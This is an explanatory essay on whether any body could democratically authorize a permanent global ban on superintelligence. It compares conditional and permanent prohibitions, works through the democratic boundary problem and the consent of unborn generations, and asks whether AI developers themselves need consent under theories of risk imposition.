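# Who could authorize a permanent global ban on superintelligence

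## What a permanent ban would involve and what a democratic mandate is

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion and political strategy. Many leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, legislators have proposed delaying or banning it, and a few want a permanent global ban. Such a ban would bind everyone alive today and everyone born later, but no existing body has an electorate that includes even all the people alive today. It is therefore unclear who, if anyone, could authorize the ban.

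Definitions of superintelligence vary, and what a ban forbids depends on which one it uses. The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, with "most" in place of "essentially all". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, sets a still lower bar and includes any system that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. An AI that did most office work as well as a competent employee might count under the bill but would fall far short of the Statement's description.

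### Pause, conditional prohibition and permanent ban

A pause stops work for a stated period, after which work may resume whether or not anyone has learned how to do it safely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). A slowdown is weaker still, because labs keep building. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

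A conditional prohibition has no fixed length and lasts until stated conditions are met. The model is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Soon after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 32,214 names in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Rost (2026) gives a figure above 133,000 in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

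The Statement proper is one sentence long, and it makes public support a condition for lifting the prohibition, not for imposing it. A government could therefore forbid superintelligence against the wishes of most of its citizens and still be acting within the text. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition, since "not lifted before" sets only a minimum. (The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, uses "until" instead, which suggests that the prohibition would end when both conditions hold.) The Statement also leaves open who would impose the prohibition, whose public would have to buy in, and how much support counts as "strong". The reason for requiring public support only to lift the prohibition is the view that building superintelligence needs permission. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, complained in Hardin's release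 that no developer had asked humanity whether its project was acceptable.

Commentators have given this one sentence different labels. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls it a ban in its title. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) describes a pause, and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes a moratorium. Russell, who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a requirement for adequate safety measures. The difference matters when people cite public support. The institute released a US poll alongside the Statement, and its headline figure was that 64% opposed developing superintelligence before it is safe. Fewer than half of them supported anything like a permanent ban. Transformer's *Meghan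 Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while a further 34% would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

Conditions can also differ in kind. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces a joint statement of 29 September 2026 in which civil society groups demanded a moratorium on "frontier AI", meaning advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. This category is far broader than superintelligence. The groups' five conditions include independent certification, disclosure of safety failures and legal liability for executives, all of which governments could legislate. None of the five is a test of public support. The Future of Life Institute's requests to governments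 that month did not include public buy-in either. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for licensing regimes under which companies must guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it, and for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A licensing regime is legally a conditional prohibition, because the activity is unlawful until a regulator is satisfied.

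A permanent ban has no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. The Sanders–Casar bill would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a treaty that would postpone it, potentially for decades. To make a ban permanent and global, somebody would have to be able to detect and stop a forbidden project in any country for as long as people know how to build computers.

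The belief that nobody can build superintelligence safely today supports a conditional prohibition. A permanent one also requires believing that nobody ever will, or that people should do without superintelligence even if it were safe. Some signatories of the Statement hold views that fit a conditional ban, and others hold views that fit a permanent one. At the launch, Bengio spoke of what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", objections that a proof of safety would not answer.

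In practice, a conditional prohibition could end up being permanent. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology since fire had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and concluded that the prohibition would last more or less forever. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists the risk of a temporary measure becoming permanent among the arguments against a moratorium on digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own). A permanent ban could also turn out to be temporary, because legislatures can repeal laws that have no end date. The two still differ in what it takes to justify ending them. Once a conditional prohibition's conditions are met, its defenders can no longer justify it on its own terms. A permanent ban sets no such conditions, so its opponents must make the whole case for repeal.

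The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the Statement's "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. He said that he would have kept silent if the Statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, because he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

### Legitimacy, legality, acceptance and correctness

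Suppose a town council forbids farmers in a village upstream to use a certain pesticide. The decision is correct, because the pesticide is poisoning the river that the town and village share. It is legal, because an old statute gives the council power over the whole river. The villagers, who have always left river matters to the town, accept it and obey without complaint. But they have no vote in town elections and never agreed to let the council rule them, so on most democratic views the council had no right to decide for them, and its decision lacks legitimacy. If the village's own elected council had studied the pesticide and mistakenly allowed it, that decision would have been legitimate but wrong.

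*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, by Buchanan and Keohane, distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. The sociologist Max Weber used the second sense and held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), that such belief produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. Those who draft a ban therefore have a practical reason to care about acceptance, since a rule meant to outlast every current government will need willing obedience from people who had no part in making it.

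Even within one constitution, a law can be legally valid without being legitimate. Ekins explains in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that Acts of the UK Parliament remain legally valid even when they breach constitutional limits, and that nobody can challenge their validity in court.

Philosophers disagree about how far correctness and legitimacy are independent. Some define legitimacy as a minimum of justice. John Rawls held that legitimate institutions may be unjust, but that just ones are always legitimate. Philip Pettit disagreed, arguing that a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is illegitimate. For Joseph Raz, authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Raz's test does not require a vote. If superintelligence would in fact kill everyone, a small council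 of experts that forbade it might pass the test, and so might the town council with its pesticide rule. David Estlund replies, in Rost's summary, that this confuses the expert with the boss, because knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command. Much of the dispute over who may ban superintelligence is about whether that reply succeeds when the danger is extinction.

### What a mandate adds to approval

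A democratic mandate is authority to make a particular decision, given by the people the decision binds, through a procedure that treats them as equals. It differs from approval, which is only an attitude. If every owner in a block of flats would welcome a new roof, a builder who hears this in conversation, replaces the roof and sends out bills has their approval but no mandate. If the owners had met and voted under the building's rules to accept the builder's quote, even those who voted against it would owe their share.

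The idea that authority must be transferred goes back at least to John Locke. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, each person begins with authority over their own affairs, and a government acquires authority only if people transfer it by consent. A petition doesn't transfer authority. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence were self-selected, and anyone who disagreed could only decline to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people are opposed. The signatures also didn't empower any particular body to act.

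*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) groups the usual defences of democracy into three: it makes the use of power legitimate, it distributes power in a way that reflects people's equal moral standing, and it draws on more knowledge than a few rulers have. The third defence concerns whether decisions are correct. The first two, which concern legitimacy and equality, explain why a mandate can bind the losing side, whose members had the same say as everyone else and can see that they did. Thomas Christiano, another theorist Rost surveys, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognize.

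### Four questions for any procedure

Whether a procedure could supply a mandate depends on who counts, what question they answer, how their answers are combined into a decision, and how long the decision binds. National lawmaking has workable, if imperfect, answers to all four questions, but a permanent global ban puts each of those answers in doubt.

When a parliament passes a law, an existing electoral roll mostly settles who gets a say. The world has no electoral roll, and countries disagree about whether there should be a common decision. In September 2026, according to Aguirre, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Two days later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it through new global governance, as Borenstein and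 Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). A global ban would have to bind Americans too, and it is unclear whose votes could authorize that over their government's refusal. A permanent ban would also bind people who cannot be consulted because they do not exist yet.

The question is harder to word. A voter who wants superintelligence forbidden until it is safe has no good answer to a yes-or-no question about forbidding it forever. If the American poll is any guide, organizers could gain or lose the support of a third of the electorate by choosing "forever" or "until it is safe". The question would also have to define superintelligence the same way in every language. And to vote on a permanent ban, people would have to judge circumstances they cannot picture, including a future in which researchers have found a safe method.

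Combining the answers is simpler within one country than across several. In a world of three states with 100, 10 and 10 voters, if 70 people in the large state and 4 in each small one favour a ban, it has the support of 78 of 120 voters, or 65%, but a majority in only one state of three. Counting people and counting states can each be defended as treating the parties equally, yet they give opposite results. A narrow defeat is also easier to accept in ordinary politics, where the losers can try again at the next election, than when the decision is permanent.

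Under standard British constitutional doctrine, a law binds only until a later Parliament repeals it. Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words / Parliamentary sovereignty* (2014) paraphrases the doctrine as saying that Parliament can enact, amend or repeal any law, and Ekins adds one exception, that it may not bind its successors. Rawls found a related idea in Locke, distinguishing the "originating consent" that sets up a government from the "joining consent" by which people go on judging it afterwards. A permanent ban that later generations can repeal lasts only as long as they allow it, while one they cannot repeal binds them without giving them a chance to consent. It is also unclear who could repeal a global ban. Either one powerful state could end it for everyone by resuming work on superintelligence, or every state would have to agree to end it.

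## Whose consent would count

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody has to decide who may take part before it begins. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius illustrates it with the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 settlement of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic approved the agreement in referendums, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote across the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have called either electorate gerrymandered, though both could be sincere democrats. A referendum on which electorate to use would have raised the same dispute over who could vote in it.

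Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who should belong to the group that decides. Frederick Whelan concluded in a 1983 article that democratic theory could not answer it, because a group has to exist before it can decide anything democratically. A ban on superintelligence would run into the same difficulty. If the 22 countries that backed human control of AI in September 2026 put a worldwide ban to a vote of their own citizens, everyone else could object that nobody had asked them whether those were the right electorates.

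Arrhenius thinks Whelan gave up too soon. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, argue about what well-being is rather than voting on it, and theorists can likewise argue about who is entitled to a say. The two leading answers are the all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle, and *Who Should Decide?* notes that both would radically expand the franchise.

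### Everyone a ban would affect

In the usual modern form of the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The principle descends from a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all", which Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces back at least to the Justinian Code. The principle is hard to apply because who is affected can depend on what is decided. Suppose a council must run a new road past either Ann's house or Ben's. If only people whose lives actually change are entitled to a say, whether Ann or Ben should have voted depends on the route chosen, so nobody can know until the vote is over.

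In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed including everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. That covers Ann and Ben, but also a great many others, because the council could have spent the money on something else. Goodin accepted that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", as Lagerspetz (2015) quotes him in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. He conceded that this might be wildly impractical and suggested looking for the closest workable approximation.

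Lagerspetz objects that theorists wanted the principle to draw boundaries between electorates, and that on Goodin's reading it can't draw any. On Arrhenius's narrower reading, people have a claim if the options actually under discussion differ in value for them, and they should have less influence the less likely they are to be affected. Icelanders would then have no claim over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, though they might have one over the teachers' hairspray if it destroyed the ozone layer.

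The dispute between Arrhenius's narrow reading and Goodin's broad one hardly matters for a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence could kill everyone, while advocates of superintelligence expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. If either side has even a modest chance of being right, every living person has a great deal at stake, so both readings lead to the same worldwide constituency. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* raises the further objection that deciding who counts as affected is itself political, because it depends on a disputable theory of interests. This is a serious problem for trade policy or broadcasting rules, but less serious here, since any plausible theory of interests will include staying alive.

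A more fundamental objection is that having a stake in a decision doesn't give anyone a right to help make it. Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) gives the example of job candidates, whom a selection committee must consider fairly but need not include in making the decision. Arrhenius answers Nozick by distinguishing between kinds of influence. The woman should have a veto, and the suitors may send flowers and poems. Miller thinks such replies stretch the word "influence" until it no longer means taking part in the decision.

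Miller's point somewhat weakens the case for giving everyone in the world a say in the ban, since a conscientious government could weigh foreigners' interests without giving them a vote. But a selection committee can be impartial partly because its members aren't applying for the job, while everyone deciding about superintelligence would be affected by the decision. They might also have large investments in AI, or represent citizens who stood to gain much more than foreigners did. Foreigners could therefore rely less on fair consideration from them than on a vote.

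Even if everyone should have a say, not everyone should necessarily have an equal one. Some defenders of the all-affected principle think people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, and a patient with an incurable disease may have more to lose from a ban than a healthy person of the same age. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin defends "one person, one vote" by arguing that an elected body decides many matters, so people with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. This argument is weaker for single-purpose bodies, such as water boards, and for a one-off world vote on superintelligence, which would decide only one matter. Weighting votes by stake wouldn't help much because, as Goodin points out, people asked to report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them.

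### Everyone a ban would coerce

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision legally binds or coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, applied it to immigration. He argues that democracy requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state owes foreigners a justification too. This justification must be an actual process in which they can take part as free and equal people, not merely a set of reasons they ought to accept. He also rules out a simple majority vote in which an entrenched majority imposes its will on an entrenched minority without giving reasons.

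Abizadeh argues that critics who say democracy needs a bounded people assume what they need to prove. Whoever draws a boundary exercises power over the people it leaves out, who had no part in drawing it. He concludes that the demos, or constituency, is in principle unbounded. Separate states may still be legitimate, but only if everyone can take part in the institutions that divide authority among them, and no such institutions exist at the global level.

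A ban on superintelligence seems to fit this argument, since it would threaten people with punishment wherever it applied. But David Miller's reply to Abizadeh on borders suggests that the ban might not coerce most people in the relevant sense. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, reports Miller as holding that laws need democratic justification only if they compel people to do something, and not if they forbid something but leave people enough worthwhile options. A ban on superintelligence would only forbid something, and nearly everyone would still have plenty of worthwhile options. Miller's example was a Scottish landowner who threatens to have trespassers on a remote island shot. Most people have never wanted to build a superintelligence, just as they have never wanted to visit that island.

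Abizadeh answers that a threat of force subjects people to someone else's will even if they don't want to do what it forbids. Jane coerces Peter if she threatens to kill him for eating at a particular Thai restaurant, even if he has many other restaurants to choose from. Most people don't want to commit murder, but few democrats would exempt the law against murder from democratic control. This seems right, and exempting a ban on superintelligence would be especially odd, because the few hundred people able to build one would be owed a vote but the billions whose future the ban would shape would not.

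*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes a stricter test, under which a state owes democratic justification only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion. A tourist does not meet this test because she can leave a country whose laws she dislikes. Nobody could leave the territory of a permanent worldwide ban, and it would have no end date, so even critics of Abizadeh who apply this test would have to include everyone under the ban.

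### The case for bounded peoples

Miller doubts that a single principle can determine the constituency. He distinguishes who decides, where and to whom the decision applies, and which issues are open to decision, and he wants to settle all three by asking which groups can govern themselves well. One test is political equality. The minority loses any single vote, but when the same people decide many issues over the years, each can expect to win fairly often. Another test is solidarity, because people accept decisions they dislike more readily when they trust their fellow citizens to do the same. Existing states often do better on both tests than a world electorate would.

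A one-off world referendum on a permanent ban would do badly on Miller's test of equality, because the losers would have no later votes to win and would share few institutions with the people who outvoted them. Miller would rather have states negotiate. He holds that international rules can be legitimate without direct democratic control, and that proposals to democratize the United Nations look less attractive once one considers how they would work.

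The usual objection is that a self-governing people can impose risks on foreigners. Arrhenius imagines American voters choosing between two nuclear test sites, one that would send fallout onto US citizens in Nevada and one that would send it into Mexico. They choose the second, and if existing borders settle who decides, their choice is not undemocratic. His real example is the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen. Danes would have borne much of the harm from a serious accident but had almost no democratic influence over where the plant went. A country that built superintelligence, or enforced a worldwide ban on it, would put far more foreigners in the position of the Danes.

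Miller can accept much of this. He allows for moving a decision to a higher level, or even merging two political units, when their interests are too entangled for either to decide alone. Goodin starts from the opposite side but proposes something similar. He prefers a higher tier of government with limited powers, its representatives elected by everyone whom states affect or subject to their laws across borders. This tier would handle enough matters for people's stakes to balance out, while local electorates would keep control of local affairs. Miller, by contrast, would leave most authority with national peoples. Goodin's tier would also need to be authorized and set up before it could authorize a ban.

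### People in countries that never sign

Under both the all-affected and all-subjected principles, the constituency for a ban that applies everywhere is everyone alive. Neither principle excludes artificial minds simply for being artificial. *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) summarizes a paper in which Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that AI systems would have to meet standards of agency and be the sort of thing that others can wrong, and that they may never do so. The two principles give different constituencies when some countries refuse to join.

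Suppose 150 countries sign a treaty outlawing superintelligence within their borders, but one country with a large AI industry doesn't sign. The treaty still affects that country's people, because it could protect them from a dangerous project abroad or deprive them of a medicine that a foreign superintelligence would have discovered. They should therefore have a say under the all-affected principle, but they have no claim yet under the all-subjected principle, because the treaty neither binds nor coerces them.

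The position of people in a country that refuses to sign changes if the signatories make it a crime for anyone anywhere to build superintelligence. States already claim this kind of jurisdiction over piracy, terrorism, and counterfeiting of their own currency, and Goodin argues that foreigners bound by such laws should have a vote on them. Miller replies that a foreign statute most people have never heard of doesn't affect their lives in the way that would entitle them to a vote. He thinks states should generally stop passing such laws and make reciprocal arrangements instead. If the signatories also used force against projects in the country that refused, its people would be coerced by any definition.

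Under the all-subjected principle, whose consent the sponsors of a ban need depends on whom the ban binds. If it binds only people in the signatory states, the sponsors need a mandate only from those people, but the ban isn't global. If it binds everyone, they need a mandate that includes people whose governments have refused to take part and may not let them vote. Under the all-affected principle, people in the countries that refused are entitled to a say whether or not the ban binds them.

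### People not yet born

A permanent ban would bind future people, who cannot be given a vote on it. Children are an easier case because they are alive, their parents can speak for them, and most of them will be able to vote within eighteen years. People born in the next century cannot tell us whether they consent, or correct anyone who answers for them. Theorists and governments have tried several substitutes for their consent.

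Hypothetical consent is what future people would reasonably agree to. Under Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, as Lagerspetz explains it, a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it in rational discussion, whether or not the discussion takes place, so the test can include future people. They might well accept a ban if the alternative were extinction. It is much less clear that they would accept one after researchers had found a safe way to build superintelligence, so hypothetical consent supports a conditional ban more readily than a permanent one. It also can't supply a democratic mandate. As Abizadeh points out, laws that everyone has reason to accept would still lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat had decreed them.

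A trustee must manage property for the benefit of other people, sometimes including people not yet born, and doesn't need their consent to do so. Under England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a court can approve changes to a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, provided that the changes benefit them. If living people are trustees of the world in this sense, they may forbid a technology that could destroy it, but forbidding it forever would be harder to justify. In English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to the whole of a trust can normally end it and take the property, even if the trustees object. A ban that later generations could never lift would deny them that power.

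The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for later generations. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting the same objective, and it must publish its response. The commissioner can embarrass a government but cannot veto its decisions or consent to them on behalf of the unborn.

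In a paper that Bowman summarizes, Arrhenius suggests that future people are entitled to proxies, or "guardian angels," who would vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. In a vote on a permanent ban, the guardians of the unborn would vastly outnumber living voters if humanity survives for long, and whoever appointed the guardians would in effect decide the result. The guardians would also have to know whether a ban was good for the people they represented, which is itself in dispute.

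Some experimental evidence suggests that proxies change decisions. Future Design, a research programme begun by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks people to take the part of later generations. In the town of Yahaba, for example, residents discussed local policy as though living in 2060. *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants were divided into groups of three, with each group representing one generation. Each group chose between two sums of money, the larger of which reduced what the next group could earn. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of future generations. Those groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without such a member.

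That is a large effect for such a small change, and it suggests that people neglect later generations partly because nobody present speaks for them. But the experimenters had already decided that later groups wanted more money, so the proxy only had to argue for that. A proxy in a debate about superintelligence would first have to work out whether future people would be better off with it or without it. Two sincere proxies could reach opposite conclusions, and the people they represented couldn't tell them which was right.

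Proxies can have legal power, as the English court does, but that power comes from a legislature that living people elected. Lagerspetz argues that representation is a form of participation only when the people represented can authorize their representatives. He thinks appointing someone to speak for the unborn may improve a decision, but isn't an exercise of their rights. A commissioner who endorsed a permanent ban would therefore be giving advice, even if a statute called it consent. Later generations could consent only once they were alive and free to reject the ban. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison debated in 1789 and 1790 how far the living may bind them until then.

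## Whether building superintelligence needs consent too

Nobody has authorized companies to build superintelligence, just as nobody has yet authorized a ban on it. In November 2025, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The lack of authorization matters only if building superintelligence needs permission.

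### The presumption of liberty

In a liberal society, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and anyone who wants to forbid something has to justify it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended this presumption in *Harm to Others* (1984), holding that coercion always needs a special justification. A chemist, for example, doesn't need a public vote to start an experiment. On this view, superintelligence research needs no mandate because it coerces nobody, but a ban does because it threatens researchers with punishment.

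Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill argue along similar lines. Del Schlangen complained in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done. The bill forbids the capacity to automate AI research, among other traits. Its sponsors say today's models already have that capacity, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading labs are developing now. Daniel Castro, president of the US technology policy think tank ITIF, objected in a statement (ITIF 2026) that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative. He added that China would not stop, so Americans would lose their lead without removing the danger.

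Schlangen's point about definitions is good, because the danger of extinction can justify banning only the systems that pose it. The complaint about punishing people for what might happen is weaker. Drunk drivers commit a crime even if they hit nobody, and Feinberg himself accepted laws against dangerous conduct. He thought legislators should weigh how grave a harm would be, how likely it was and how valuable the conduct was, so a small chance of a very grave harm could justify a ban. Castro's point about China counts against a ban in one country, but not against a global ban that governments could enforce.

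Castro's word "speculative" raises the question of who has to prove what. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. He has the same evidence, but much more to lose if he is wrong. Scientists rightly expect anyone who claims a new effect to prove it. Hansson argues that it would be irrational for policymakers to wait for that much proof when they have early signs of danger.

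### The risk to everyone else

Suppose A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses this case to show that people can wrong each other without doing any harm. A bystander could have used force to stop A, and the state could punish A afterwards. Many philosophers conclude that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, calls this the Risk Thesis.

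Some people think the builders of superintelligence need consent because they would be exposing everyone to a risk of death that hardly anyone has agreed to. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many people put the chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Even a 3% chance would mean about 240 million expected deaths. On this view, superintelligence should be prohibited by default, and its builders need a mandate to proceed. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes the related argument that the question of whether to build artificial general intelligence comes before the question of how to build it safely, and that being able to build it is not a sufficient reason to do so.

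### Why drivers don't need consent

A right not to be exposed to any risk by others would forbid almost everything. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that someone there will die, and Smith points out that making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Hansson notes that if everyone exposed to a risk had to agree to it, any resident could stop anyone else from driving, and any driver could stop the residents from heating their homes with coal. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Anyone who argues that AI developers need consent therefore has to explain why people don't need it for ordinary risks such as driving.

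One answer is that the right covers only risks above some threshold. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for fatal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that it is hard to find any above 1 in 10,000. A 3% risk is 300 times that. Robert Nozick objected that such limits are arbitrary, because a theory that counts stealing a pin as a rights violation gives no reason to ignore small probabilities. McCarthy objects with the example of a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. The pond would expose one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The river would expose a million people to a risk of 1 in a million each, and the chance that at least one of them dies would be nearly two in three. A threshold between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 would forbid the pond and allow the river.

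Neither objection helps the companies, because both suggest that thresholds permit too much. The companies could better argue that nobody has measured the risk. Traffic deaths are common enough to count, but estimates of extinction risk are judgements about something that has never happened. If the true risk were below 1 in a million, the companies could go ahead under the usual thresholds. But Hansson points out that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

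McCarthy accepts a right against all imposed risks but denies that it is absolute. Suppose you need a drug to survive, and a neighbour who is away on holiday has plenty of it. You may take some unless your neighbour also needs it to survive. McCarthy thinks people may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive therefore needs little justification, while speeding needs a stronger one, such as a badly injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent is normally impermissible, however much good it would do.

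This is the most promising rule for developers, because a superintelligence that cured most diseases would do enormous good. McCarthy doesn't say how much good is enough, so it is unclear whether a 3% risk of extinction is more like speeding to the hospital or more like the radiation. He thinks people should normally ask first, even when the good is great enough, unless asking would be too onerous. Developers could say that eight billion people are too many to ask. But that excuse is more convincing from a driver who imposes a tiny risk, or from someone who will die without a drug today, than from companies with years to plan.

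Smith thinks McCarthy's approach makes rights too easy to override, since the pleasure of eating toast would be enough to outweigh one. He also rejects McCarthy's suggestion that Russian roulette is worse than driving because the player intends to impose the risk. If someone offered A a slice of toast to play Russian roulette on B, with a revolver picked from a huge pile of mostly empty ones, A would want only the toast but would be hardly less to blame than a player who wanted to put B at risk. If Smith is right, developers of superintelligence can't defend themselves by saying that they don't want anyone to die.

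Smith's own approach distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. A toaster that kills someone has malfunctioned, but a loaded revolver that fires is working normally. People who believe that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone think that outcome would be normal, like the revolver firing. People who expect disaster only if several safeguards fail think it would be abnormal, like a death caused by a toaster.

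Compensation is another way to allow some risks without allowing all of them. McCarthy holds that people who infringe a right usually owe compensation, even if they were justified. Nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction, so developers would have to compensate people in advance for bearing the risk. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, compensation for a 3% risk would be over $300,000 per American. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that thresholds and compensation both have serious practical problems, and that without a good account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems to make the right itself untenable.

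Hansson's solution is to let people expose someone to a risk only within a system of risk-taking that is equitable and leaves her better off. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but each of them gains from being allowed to drive. He includes "equitable" to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. If a company built superintelligence, a subsistence farmer in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction as the company's shareholders in California, but the shareholders would probably benefit first. She couldn't impose a similar risk on them in return. Developers could meet Hansson's standard if they shared the benefits fairly and the farmer gained enough to justify the risk. But a promise to share would mean little unless some public body could enforce it.

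### Lost cures and income

A ban would also do harm. Someone with an incurable disease might die waiting for a treatment that a superintelligence would have found, and poor people might miss out on higher incomes. Castro's statement for ITIF mentions medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. The draft treaty's proponents concede that it would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

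About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, a ban would lead to about 6 million more deaths a year than there would otherwise be. A 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, so the ban would save lives overall if it lasted less than 40 years and lose lives overall if it lasted longer. These figures are only illustrative. They ignore everyone who would never be born after an extinction, and they assume that the risk stays the same, when further safety research might reduce it. But they show why lost benefits are a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a temporary one.

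Hansson would be wary of relying on expected deaths here. They are a good guide for seat-belt laws because road accidents are so common that actual deaths come close to the expected number, but humanity can go extinct only once. The benefits lost to a ban also depend on how much it covers. Researchers could keep using less capable AI to look for medicines if the ban applied only to superintelligence, but perhaps not if it defined superintelligence as broadly as Schlangen fears.

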